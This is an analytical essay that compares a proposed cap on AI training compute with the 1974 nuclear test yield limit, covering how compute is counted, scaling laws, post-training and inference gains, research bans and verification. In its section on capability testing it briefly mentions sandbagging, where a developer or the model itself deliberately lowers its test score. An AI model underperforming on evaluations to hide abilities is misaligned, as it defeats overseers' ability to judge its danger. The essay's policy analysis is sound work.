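Erben and colleagues would go further and exclude any synthetic data that a developer could reuse to train other models, whether or not it is public. They compare it to data that people write, which a developer can also store and reuse. They acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble supports counting it.

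Erben and colleagues make an exception for data that depends on the state of the model during training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, some 540 times the 10^11 or so needed to train on it. If a developer could leave out such a search, it could report 2 × 10^21 FLOP for a process that took more than 10^24. They would count the search, because the moves were useful mainly to the version of the program that produced them. MIRI's definition of a training run also covers repeated self-play.

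### Discarded experiments

Before a large run, developers train many smaller models to find out which methods work. The Commission does not count experiments that improve the final model only through "lessons learnt by humans", and Erben and colleagues do not count abandoned branches of training. The 1974 treaty similarly let a weapons laboratory use everything it had learned from earlier tests without adding their yields to that of the next one.

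MIRI appears to be stricter. Its definition of a training run includes large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters, in which a developer trains a model repeatedly with different settings and keeps the best ones, so the discarded trials would seem to count too. This suits MIRI's aim of slowing the discovery of better training methods, but an inspector would have to decide where one search ends and the next begins.

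### Number formats

Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. With half as many bits, a chip can typically perform twice as many operations a second. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit format is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. They and the Commission therefore count all operations equally.

MIRI's *Article II* counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, a run of 6 × 10^23 operations in 32-bit format would count as 1.2 × 10^24 and exceed the cap. A run of 10^24 operations in 8-bit format would still count as 10^24, so using fewer than 16 bits would not lower a developer's count.

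New designs could make the count harder to interpret. BitNet, an experimental type of model, replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues estimate that the factor of 6 in the usual formula for training compute could fall to 0.16 for such models. A model with a conventional total of 3.75 × 10^25 FLOP would then count as only 10^24. That estimate is shaky because it treats a saving in energy as a saving in operations, and an addition is still an operation even if it uses little energy. SB 53 avoids part of the problem by counting integer operations as well as floating-point ones.

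### Why distance and time can't separate training runs

Two 100-kiloton explosions on different days do not add up to a 200-kiloton explosion, because the energy of each is gone within moments and can't be saved for the next test. The negotiators could therefore count explosions as one test only if they occurred within a set distance and a fraction of a second of each other.

A training run produces a file that a developer can store for a year, copy to another country and merge with a model that another company trained. Runs that take place years and continents apart can therefore contribute to the same model, and simultaneous runs in the same building may be unrelated.

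Measuring each part separately, as the 1976 treaty required for large group explosions, wouldn't solve this either. Inspectors could measure five training runs at exactly 9 × 10^23 FLOP each, and the developer could still merge the models the following year. The treaty didn't have this problem because ten explosions of 150 kilotons could not be combined into a single explosion of 1,500 kilotons after they had been measured.

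MIRI treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same job. This makes it harder for a developer to escape monitoring by spreading one run over several buildings, but it does nothing about finished models that someone combines later.

A cap would instead need to track each model's ancestry. To apply the Commission's rule for merged models, an inspector has to know which models were merged and how much compute each took to train, even if another company trained them. Erben and colleagues warn that what counts as a separate training run is becoming less clear as developers move to continuous training in several stages.

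Counting earlier training toward the limit would also create a problem for models that predate an agreement. Any further training of a model already above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, even a small change to make it safer. MIRI's draft avoids this with a separate limit for post-training, but it would still need a rule for how often a developer can use that limit.

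## Does compute track danger as yield tracks destructive power?

Even if inspectors could count every operation correctly, the total would be worth limiting only if models trained with more compute were also more dangerous. Yield has a milder version of this problem. It is a physical property that observers with good enough instruments should agree on, but governments cared about what a warhead could destroy, and ten times the yield doesn't destroy ten times as much.

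### From kilotons to damage

The blast from an explosion spreads through a volume that grows with the cube of the distance. The distance at which it can still knock down a given type of building therefore grows roughly with the cube root of the yield. For one megaton compared with 150 kilotons:

(1,000 / 150)^(1/3) ≈ 1.9

The megaton explosion has 6.7 times the energy but reaches only 1.9 times as far, and it devastates about 3.5 times the area. A country that divided the same megaton among six or seven warheads of 150 kilotons, and spaced them so that the damage didn't overlap, could devastate almost twice as much ground as with the single large one. (Heat follows a different rule. In clear air, the distance at which it causes burns grows more like the square root of the yield.)

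Against a missile silo, accuracy matters more than yield. Reinforced concrete underground survives anything but a very close hit. Suppose a warhead destroys the silo if it lands within a distance R, and half of all warheads land within a distance M of the target. The usual estimate of the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/M)^2)

The table applies the cube-root rule to a hypothetical silo that a one-megaton warhead can destroy from 400 metres away. A 150-kiloton warhead would have to land within about 213 metres to destroy it.

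| Yield | Half of warheads land within | Chance of destroying the silo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megaton | 400 metres | 50% |
| 150 kilotons | 400 metres | 18% |
| 150 kilotons | 200 metres | 54% |

Halving the typical miss distance has the same effect as multiplying the yield by eight, so in this example it more than makes up for the smaller warhead. The 1974 treaty limited the yield of tests but not the accuracy of missiles. This weakens the White House's claim that the limit would restrain first-strike capability. It also weakens the sceptics' complaint that the United States would be left unable to destroy hardened targets, since it could build more accurate missiles instead.

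Yield was therefore an imperfect measure of military value, but its relation to blast is fixed. A 150-kiloton explosion would do the same damage to a building at a given distance today as in 1974. Errors in yield also have a proportionally smaller effect on blast radius, which grows with the cube root of yield. A test at twice the limit would have reached only 26 per cent further than one at the limit.

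### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are the nearest thing AI has to the cube-root rule. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Rosenfeld and colleagues found in 2020 that a model's error falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and data, and Kaplan and colleagues soon afterwards named the pattern and popularised it for language models.

The error in question is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69, the negative natural logarithm of 0.5. If it gave the correct token a probability of one quarter, the loss is 1.39. Averaged over a large sample of text, the loss follows a curve of roughly this form:

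L = E + a × C^(−b)

Here C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is not perfectly predictable. If b were 0.05, ten times as much compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about 11 per cent. A developer can train a few small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

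But nobody is afraid of a low loss as such. A government wants to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid, and the loss averages over everything in the sample, most of which has nothing to do with either. A specific ability can also appear suddenly while the average improves smoothly. Take a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
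|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Someone who tested only the finished task would see almost no success at first and then a rapid rise. Researchers call abilities that seem to appear this way emergent. A tester could in principle measure the individual steps instead, but Heim and Koessler, who argue for compute thresholds, note that finding the right smooth measure is hard. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that well-chosen measures remove only some of the irregularity.

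Erben and colleagues conclude that compute allows rough predictions of performance averaged over many tasks but is not reliable for a single one. Two other findings are consistent with this. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that Owen found in 2024 that performance on two broad collections of test questions was predictable.

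*Small-Scale Experiments* cites a finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, even when their size and design differ, provided they learned from the same data. But developers don't all use the same data, and they keep improving it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and so can't forecast precisely what the whole field will produce.

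### The case for counting compute anyway

Heim and Koessler (2024) set out the argument most fully in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Because none of these links is perfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". For example, if each link had a correlation of 0.9, and compute were connected to risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.73.

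They still prefer compute as a first measure because the more accurate ones are harder to use. A developer can estimate compute before training, and a cloud provider can check how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also harder to cheat on than a test. A company could train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the underlying ability, but with a given set of methods it can't cut its training compute much without getting a weaker model.

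Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a threshold can spare small developers. At the chip rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. MIRI estimates that a run at its proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP costs around $1 million.

Erben and colleagues make much the same case, and MIRI adapted its list of advantages from theirs. Heim also co-wrote both the Erben study and the article by Pistillo and colleagues, so the four endorsements are not fully independent. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus among researchers on compute thresholds. Some favour them if governments design them well, others would avoid them as a poor measure of risk, and a third group would use them only alongside a more direct measure of risk.

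MIRI also uses the argument for a purpose that Erben and colleagues did not intend. They recommend using a threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time, and advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability over the years. Identifying the most advanced models only requires that compute rank today's models roughly. A cap is harder to set because it must keep every future model below a fixed level of danger. MIRI responds that compute would track capability better under its agreement than it does now, because the agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms.

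### The case against

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made an early case against compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as saying that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper lacked nuance about the purpose of such thresholds.

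Erben and colleagues later answered her point by point and conceded a good deal. They accept, for instance, that better methods will let smaller models match larger ones, but point out that the European Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact. This is a good defence of the EU's law, but it does little to support a cap based on compute alone, because the Commission would be relying on other evidence to catch the models that the compute count missed.

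#### Better data

Results on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, show how much data can matter. According to Erben and colleagues, developers once needed a model with about 34 billion parameters to solve 80 per cent of the problems. Researchers then raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45 to 68 per cent by training it further on high-quality synthetic data, using about 2 per cent as much compute as its original training. Models with only 125 million parameters reached 63 per cent.

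A regulator predicting that score from model size or compute would have been badly wrong. But these small models had specialised, and they seem to lack larger models' ability to reason across many subjects. The result is more worrying for a cap meant to stop one dangerous skill than for one meant to stop superintelligence.

#### More post-training

In 2024, Heim and Koessler could treat post-training as a minor complication. It usually used about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. Excluding a small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was 14 per cent. Post-training could already improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, but they did not expect it to let developers "leapfrog" several generations of larger models.

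Around September 2024, developers found better ways to train models to reason through a problem before answering. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its rough example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

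Epoch concludes that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks such as coding. Had the old trend continued, GPT-5 would have used about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-4.5 had been a disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

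This wasn't an isolated case. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly outperform its best competitors. During this period, training compute was a poor way to rank the models at the very top, which is what Erben and colleagues recommend using it for.

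A tenfold saving does not show that compute had stopped mattering. It is within the range that Heim and Koessler had already given for post-training, and smaller than the jump of several generations that they thought unlikely. Epoch also expected the saving to be temporary. Post-training had used so little compute that developers could multiply it many times over, but once it took up a large share of the compute budget, further gains would again require larger budgets. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5.

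Outsiders can't easily check that prediction because developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute. There seem to be no reliable public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, including GPT-6, so anyone who claims that the link between compute and capability has recently recovered, or that it has broken down further, lacks the most relevant figures. A treaty with inspectors would give governments these figures, but only after they had chosen the first cap.

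The final training run is also only part of a developer's computing. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. By Epoch's estimate, OpenAI's spending on computing for research and training was due to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even as the final run for its main model probably shrank. Large-scale computing still seems to have been necessary for progress, but a per-run limit would not have counted much of it.

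#### More computation when the model is in use

A user can also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer. Running a trained model is called inference. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers from which a program picks the best. If a model solves a hard problem on 5 per cent of its attempts, and the program can recognise a correct solution, then 100 independent attempts give

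1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99%

chance of at least one success. This works well for computer code or mathematical proofs, which a program can check, and less well where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

These extra attempts take very little compute compared with training. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Ten thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each would take 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, about a millionth of a training run at MIRI's cap. Pistillo and colleagues give a similar comparison for GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and takes about 3 × 10^11 for a single inference. A trillion inferences would use as much compute as the training.

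*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that training-compute thresholds could fail because users could run a model below the threshold with more inference compute and raise it to the level of one above it. However, gains from extra inference often level off until researchers find a way to extend them, and a model at the level of GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. In at least one published test, though, performance kept rising as inference compute grew by a factor of 10,000.

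The obvious remedy, adding inference to the total, would make the same model legal for a person who asked it short questions and illegal for one who let it run all night. Inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as how developers train them. Erben and colleagues leave inference out of a threshold aimed at developers because most of it happens after the developer has finished, but they would count inference that forms part of training.

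The yield limit had a comparable gap, since it did not stop a country from aiming several 150-kiloton warheads at one target. But military planners could calculate what several warheads would do, whereas nobody has a reliable formula for what a model will be able to do with a thousand times more inference compute.

#### Small models and harmless large ones

Some dangerous uses don't need much compute. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes low-compute models, all below the EU threshold, that people have misused or could misuse. An attacker seeking help designing a deadly pathogen might need very little compute. The paper acknowledges that compute limits can still restrict attacks that grow with available compute, such as a very large harmful campaign.

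Specialised biological models, for example, generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler, and their abilities depend much more on the quality of the data. President Biden's executive order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether even that threshold made sense, because there was little evidence for scaling laws in biology and many laboratories could afford a training run of that size.

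*The LLM Mirage* (2026) points out that a single compute threshold will also catch large systems that have nothing to do with weapons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, use vastly different amounts of compute, and that the compute figure doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model.

### Could governments measure something better?

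The main alternative is to test what a model can do. Tests measure danger more directly than a count of operations does, but a model that shows no dangerous ability in a test may still have one. A slightly different prompt can change the result, the testers may not know how to draw out an ability, and the developer or even the model might deliberately lower its score, which researchers call sandbagging. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers compute as the trigger for a pause because tests can't detect kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

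Tests of a finished model also come too late to stop its training, which is why MIRI would limit compute instead. This is a strong argument against replacing a cap with such tests, but a weaker one against testing during the run. Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds, and inspectors could test each copy and stop the run if they saw warning signs. MIRI's own draft provides for such pauses. A dangerous ability could still appear between two tests, or only after post-training.

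Effective compute is an attempt to combine the two approaches. If new methods let a developer do with 10^24 FLOP what older ones needed 3 × 10^24 to do, the effective compute is 3 × 10^24. But the answer depends on which measure of performance the two models have to match. Regulators could choose the loss, which again may not track specific dangers closely, or a set of tests, which would bring in all the problems of testing. Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now, though companies can use it internally to decide when to test a model.

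Governments could also limit spending, but they would have to decide whether salaries and failed experiments count. A dollar cap would also loosen automatically as computing gets cheaper. Erben and colleagues use an estimate of about 1.35 times more FLOP per dollar each year. At that rate, a spending limit that allowed 10^25 FLOP today would allow about 4.5 × 10^25 in five years. That might be acceptable for a law aimed at rich companies. The *California Report* warns that a threshold based on company size could catch large firms in other industries that are only trying out AI.

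| Measure | Available before training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Misses better data, better methods and inference |
| Capability tests | No, though testing can begin during the run | A failed test doesn't prove that an ability is absent |
| Effective compute | Only as an unreliable forecast | Depends on the chosen measure of performance |
| Spending | Yes, as an estimate | Unclear what to include; allows more compute as prices fall |
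| Number of users | No | Unknown until after release |

None of these can replace compute as an early signal, which is why many proposals combine it with something else. Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which models deserve attention, and tests and risk assessments to decide what the developer must do. The *California Report* similarly concludes that compute may work best as a cheap first screen. A cap could borrow part of this design by having inspectors use compute to decide which runs need permission, and test results to decide whether a run may continue. They would prohibit outright only the runs too large for anyone to be confident about the tests. MIRI's middle band, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, already works somewhat like this.

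### How much error is tolerable?

Heim and Koessler sensibly propose that cruder measures should trigger less costly and less final requirements. A permanent ban on a training run is about as final as a requirement can be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly says that compute thresholds should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions.

A reporting threshold can probably be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction without disaster. The European and Californian thresholds already differ by that much. In the EU, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold can win an exemption by arguing its case, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a dangerous model below it. If the threshold is too low, officials have to deal with more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that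 81 would exceed 10^26. An overworked regulator might then miss the ones that matter, but it could raise the threshold or hire more staff.

With a cap, an error of a factor of ten is far more serious, and its direction matters. Suppose that a dangerous model would have taken 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train with the methods of early 2024. A cap of 10^24 would have seemed to leave a fivefold margin. If the new reasoning techniques cut the requirement tenfold, a developer could have trained an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, within the rules. The cap has to be low enough to allow for the largest gain that might come from anything not counted toward it.

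Heim and Koessler also say that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds, so that they apply to fewer models. MIRI instead attaches the strictest requirement to a very low threshold, because a cap set too high could not be undone. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

This is a reasonable argument for choosing a low cap once a government has decided to have one. It does not make compute a better measure of danger, and a low cap will prohibit many harmless models. MIRI itself describes 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute and the methods available before the agreement.

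The negotiators of 1974 could be less careful about their number than anyone setting a compute cap, because they could calculate in advance that doubling the yield would extend the reach of the blast by about a quarter. Doubling training compute might make almost no difference to what a model can do, or it might let the model complete a dangerous task that smaller ones had always failed.

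## What can still be developed just below the limit?

From March 1976, American weapons designers could no longer test a 300-kiloton warhead at full yield, but they kept designing warheads of that size and larger. The United States began producing the 335-kiloton W78 for its Minuteman III missiles in 1979, the B83 bomb, which yields up to about 1.2 megatons, in 1983, and the 300-kiloton W87 for the MX missile in 1986. Designers may have tested the W78 at high yield before the limit took effect. That is much less likely for the W87, which entered production ten years after the limit began.

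### Testing a large warhead with a smaller explosion

A modern strategic warhead explodes in two stages. In the primary, chemical explosives squeeze a few kilograms of plutonium or uranium until a chain reaction starts, and a little heavy hydrogen gas in the core fuses and boosts the reaction. X-rays from the primary then compress and ignite the secondary, which supplies most of the yield in a large warhead. Von Hippel and colleagues estimate from public information that boosting needs a yield of about one kiloton, and that a primary must yield about ten kilotons to ignite a high-yield secondary.

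A laboratory could therefore test the complete primary of a megaton bomb at about a fifteenth of the legal limit. The primary was also the source of almost all the known reliability problems in American warheads, according to von Hippel and colleagues. They quote a Los Alamos scientist who said that laboratory experiments could not accurately predict how a boosted device would perform.

Designers could check the secondary by building a version that released less energy and calculating what the full-yield version would do. The Soviet Union had shown that this was possible in 1961, when it tested a 100-megaton design at about 50 megatons by replacing uranium with lead. The American details are still secret, but it is fairly safe to infer that the laboratories tested the W87 at reduced yield, because its full yield was twice the limit the United States had agreed to observe.

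Engineers also used underground tests to find out whether military equipment would survive nearby radiation, and these tests didn't need a large explosion. The radiation's intensity is roughly proportional to the yield divided by the square of the distance, so equipment 40 metres from a 1-kiloton explosion gets about the same dose as equipment 500 metres from a 150-kiloton one.

In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Ernest Graves*, Graves, an Army general who oversaw weapons work at the Atomic Energy Commission, described what the designers wanted to protect. With more testing, he said, they might get the same yield from half the weight, which would mean a smaller and cheaper missile. Primaries make up much of the weight of most modern warheads, so designers could pursue a good part of this saving in tests of 5 to 15 kilotons. Graves also recalled that his side got the threshold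 raised to three times the figure first proposed, which implies an opening figure of 50 kilotons. In the story Timerbaev heard, the military started at 600 kilotons and Kissinger brought the figure down. The two men may have been describing different stages of the argument.

### What did the limit prevent?

The limit prevented full-yield tests of new warheads above 150 kilotons, and weapons scientists disagreed about how much that mattered. Kidder (1987), a former weapons designer at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, reviewed the American test record of the previous decade, when the limit applied. He found in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* that high confidence in the existing warheads was justified. Another report to Congress from the same year argued that even an "identical" rebuild of an old warhead needed a nuclear test, according to testimony in *Senate Hearing 105-267*.

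The limit probably also kept designers close to what they already knew. To predict an explosion several times larger than the limit allowed, they needed data from earlier high-yield tests of similar devices. Siegfried Hecker, director of Los Alamos, wrote in a 1997 letter printed with the Senate hearing that theory and laboratory experiments had never been good enough to field new modern weapons without nuclear tests.

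But the 150-kiloton limit left plenty of room for those tests. In *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, Fetter (1992) puts the minimum for a new warhead at about six tests, and notes that nearly every American weapon system got its own warhead even when an existing one would have worked. The MX, for example, could have carried a warhead from the Minuteman III.

Von Hippel and colleagues argued that a much lower limit, a strict one kiloton, would prevent the development of new types of weapon with yields above a few kilotons. If each country could also conduct a few 10-kiloton tests, designers might slowly develop weapons of up to perhaps 30 kilotons. The physics of boosting and ignition thus provided natural points at which negotiators could have set a limit to restrict design, but nobody knows of a similar point on the FLOP scale.

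Designers also had ideas for weapons that did not need a bigger explosion. In 1985, a Los Alamos official told Congress that the laboratory needed tests to develop warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding, and others that would destroy electronics with microwaves. Scientists were also working on an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. The yield limit did little to stop this research, though it didn't cause it. Much of the work was part of the Reagan administration's missile defence programme.

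### Building up to the ceiling

If a limit matters to the people working under it, their work should tend to cluster just below it, as American nuclear tests did. Von Hippel and colleagues reproduce a chart of American test yields for 1980–84 with one peak at 5–15 kilotons, mostly tests of primaries, and a second peak, at higher yields, that they attribute to the treaty. A similar peak would be harder to see in outside estimates of Soviet yields, which the Heritage Foundation said could be wrong by a factor of two.

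Navies had already built up to a ceiling in the 1920s. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the total tonnage of each country's battleships, but it limited cruisers only individually, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Most earlier cruisers had been much smaller. Within a few years Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy were all building "treaty cruisers" of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. American designers worked so hard to save weight that their first, the *Pensacola*, came out some 900 tons under the limit. Several Japanese and Italian ships exceeded the limit.

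The cruiser limit made ships bigger because it gave every navy the same standard to match. In 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan had to agree to also limit the total tonnage of these larger cruisers each could have. When Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty, they mention that it scrapped battleships but not that it encouraged navies to build cruisers.

### What would AI developers do under a cap?

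A company that could not train models above 10^24 FLOP would still have researchers, money and chips. It would have a strong incentive to look for better algorithms, cleaner data, more effective post-training and better ways to use its existing models. Developers have already made large gains from all of these without a cap.

At the threefold yearly fall in required compute that Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10^24 in

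log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years

and under MIRI's 10^22 line for unmonitored runs after another 4.2.

The cluster size that inspectors need to watch would shrink just as fast, from MIRI's 16 H100 chips to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years, inspectors would need to watch even a single chip. One discovery can also bring years' worth of progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

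A cap would change this rate, though it isn't clear in which direction. The threefold estimate comes from years when developers could test new ideas in ever larger experiments, and the benefits of some ideas may only appear at a large scale. On the other hand, many of the people who now build larger models would start looking for ways to do more with small ones.

### Do developers already stay under the thresholds?

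There appears to be no public evidence that any developer has made a model smaller to keep it under a legal threshold. The nearest thing is a blog post in which HumanXAI (2026) advises companies that fine-tune models to set a compute budget below the EU's threshold, but the post doesn't show that any company has done so. Few such companies would have needed to. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the EU's AI Office assumed no existing modification was large enough to subject the company that made it to the duties for systemic-risk models.

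Models such as DeepSeek-V3, at about a third of the EU threshold, aren't evidence that developers are deliberately staying below it, because training efficiently saves money whether or not a law exists. Better evidence would be an internal document stating that aim, or a cluster of models at around 9 × 10^24 FLOP with few just above the threshold. Outsiders would struggle to spot such a cluster because many developers keep their training compute secret.

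This is little evidence of how developers would behave under a cap, which would leave them no legal way to go higher. They would probably train models just below the limit, as the weapons laboratories did with their tests.

### Restricting the research as well

MIRI's answer is to restrict research along with training. Its reasoning is that AI improves through both more compute and better algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues covers five kinds of research:

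- training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose models or greatly reduce the compute they need
- ways to train outside monitored facilities or evade the thresholds
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

A division of the agreement's inspectorate would sort this research into "controlled" work, which it would monitor, and "banned" work. States would have to prevent banned work and could not fund, teach or publish it themselves.

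Before approving a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors also check the training code against a whitelist of permitted techniques. If they find an unfamiliar method, they can refuse the run and treat the method as evidence of restricted research. This makes secret research less worthwhile, since a developer who found a better algorithm could not openly use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP. The whitelist doesn't stop a developer from using a method efficient enough to work below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody checks. It also doesn't cover data, so a developer might still get a better model by using an approved method on better text.

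### Can anyone verify a research ban?

Chips are physical objects that a few companies make in very expensive factories, and large numbers of them draw a lot of power. Researchers can develop an idea without special factories or much power. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but they acknowledge that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

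They propose monitoring people instead. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations, while governments could protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some basic technical knowledge. The smaller estimates cover people working with current methods, and someone outside those groups might discover a different method.

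MIRI replies that a ban can work without catching everyone. Most researchers want a legal job and a good reputation, so a ban on funding and publication would drive most of them out of the field. This argument seems right for the everyday work of improving large models, which takes big teams and expensive experiments. It is less convincing for a small group that already has a promising idea and believes in it.

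The other difficulty is the burden on ordinary science. Methods for training a model to read medical scans can also improve a general-purpose model, and cheaper chips are useful to almost everyone. Article VIII of an earlier version of the text, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would restrict any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that made them more capable or more efficient. The later draft restricts only work that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and it explicitly permits research on applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling.

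The narrower wording restricts less research but requires harder judgements, because an official has to decide whether an improvement is "significant" before anyone has tested it at scale. Scher and colleagues would leave these decisions to the research division, which could also change the categories as the field developed. They say they are "not excited" about restricting research, but consider it necessary if governments want to prevent superintelligence.

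MIRI cites American secrecy law as a precedent, rather than the 1974 treaty. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. MIRI also cites export controls on encryption, which lasted until 1996. That example should worry supporters of MIRI's proposal, because strong encryption software had spread around the world by then.

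### Where extrapolation leads

Under the 1974 treaty, weapons scientists could run any calculation they liked and try any new design in tests under 150 kilotons. When the United States stopped testing altogether in 1992, its laboratories moved to simulation and, as Discover recounts, set out to get computers 10,000 times faster than any that existed then. They aimed to keep old warheads reliable, and the United States stopped fielding new designs.

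AI developers also learn from small experiments, using scaling laws to predict how a larger model will perform. But they can't build a 10^25 FLOP model without using that much compute to train it, whereas a government could build a 300-kiloton warhead without testing it at full yield, because the treaty limited only tests. In this respect, a compute cap is stricter than the yield limit was.

The nuclear precedent is weaker in another respect. A 150-kiloton test still released 150 kilotons however much weapon design improved, whereas better training methods could let a run of 10^24 FLOP produce a better model every year. MIRI's proposal therefore needs restrictions on research that the nuclear negotiators could do without.

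Small experiments would also leave developers prepared if an agreement failed. Von Hippel and colleagues saw this danger even in a one-kiloton limit, since laboratories could use tiny tests to explore the physics of larger weapons, then build those weapons if the treaty broke down. An AI company could do the same with thousands of small training runs, and unlike the weapons laboratories, it would not need years to turn the results into a finished product.

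## Is a numerical cap harder to verify than a ban?

If a treaty bans every nuclear explosion, monitors who detect one have found a violation. Under the 1974 treaty, they also had to work out whether the explosion was larger than 150 kilotons.

North Korea's test of September 2017 shows how a cap can be harder to verify than a ban. Seismologists around the world recognised it as an explosion within hours, which would have been enough to establish a violation of a full ban. But published estimates of its yield ranged from roughly 100 to 250 kilotons, so states could have disputed whether it broke a 150-kiloton limit.

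A ban is harder to verify in one way, though, because it covers explosions of a kiloton or less, which a country might be able to hide. Someone monitoring a 150-kiloton limit can ignore explosions that small.

### Finding small explosions and measuring large ones

Seismologists relate the magnitude m of an explosion to its yield Y, in kilotons, with a formula of this kind:

m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

Here b is about 0.75, and a depends mainly on the rock at and beneath the site. In hard rock, a might be 4.45. The table compares explosions in hard rock with the approximate number of earthquakes each year.

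| Explosion | Magnitude | Earthquakes a year of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons | 6.1 | About 130 (magnitude 6.0–6.9) |
| 1 kiloton | 4.5 | About 13,000 (4.0–4.9) |
| 1 kiloton in a large cavity | 2.6 | More than a million (2.0–2.9) |

The last row assumes that the cavity makes the signal 70 times weaker. The United States measured a reduction of about that size in 1966, when it exploded a 0.38-kiloton device in a cavity that an earlier test had left in a Mississippi salt dome. Muffling a very large explosion this way is much less practical, because the volume of the cavity has to grow in proportion to the yield. Monitors can dismiss most earthquakes because they are too deep or in an implausible place for a test, but at low magnitudes they also have to consider mine blasts.

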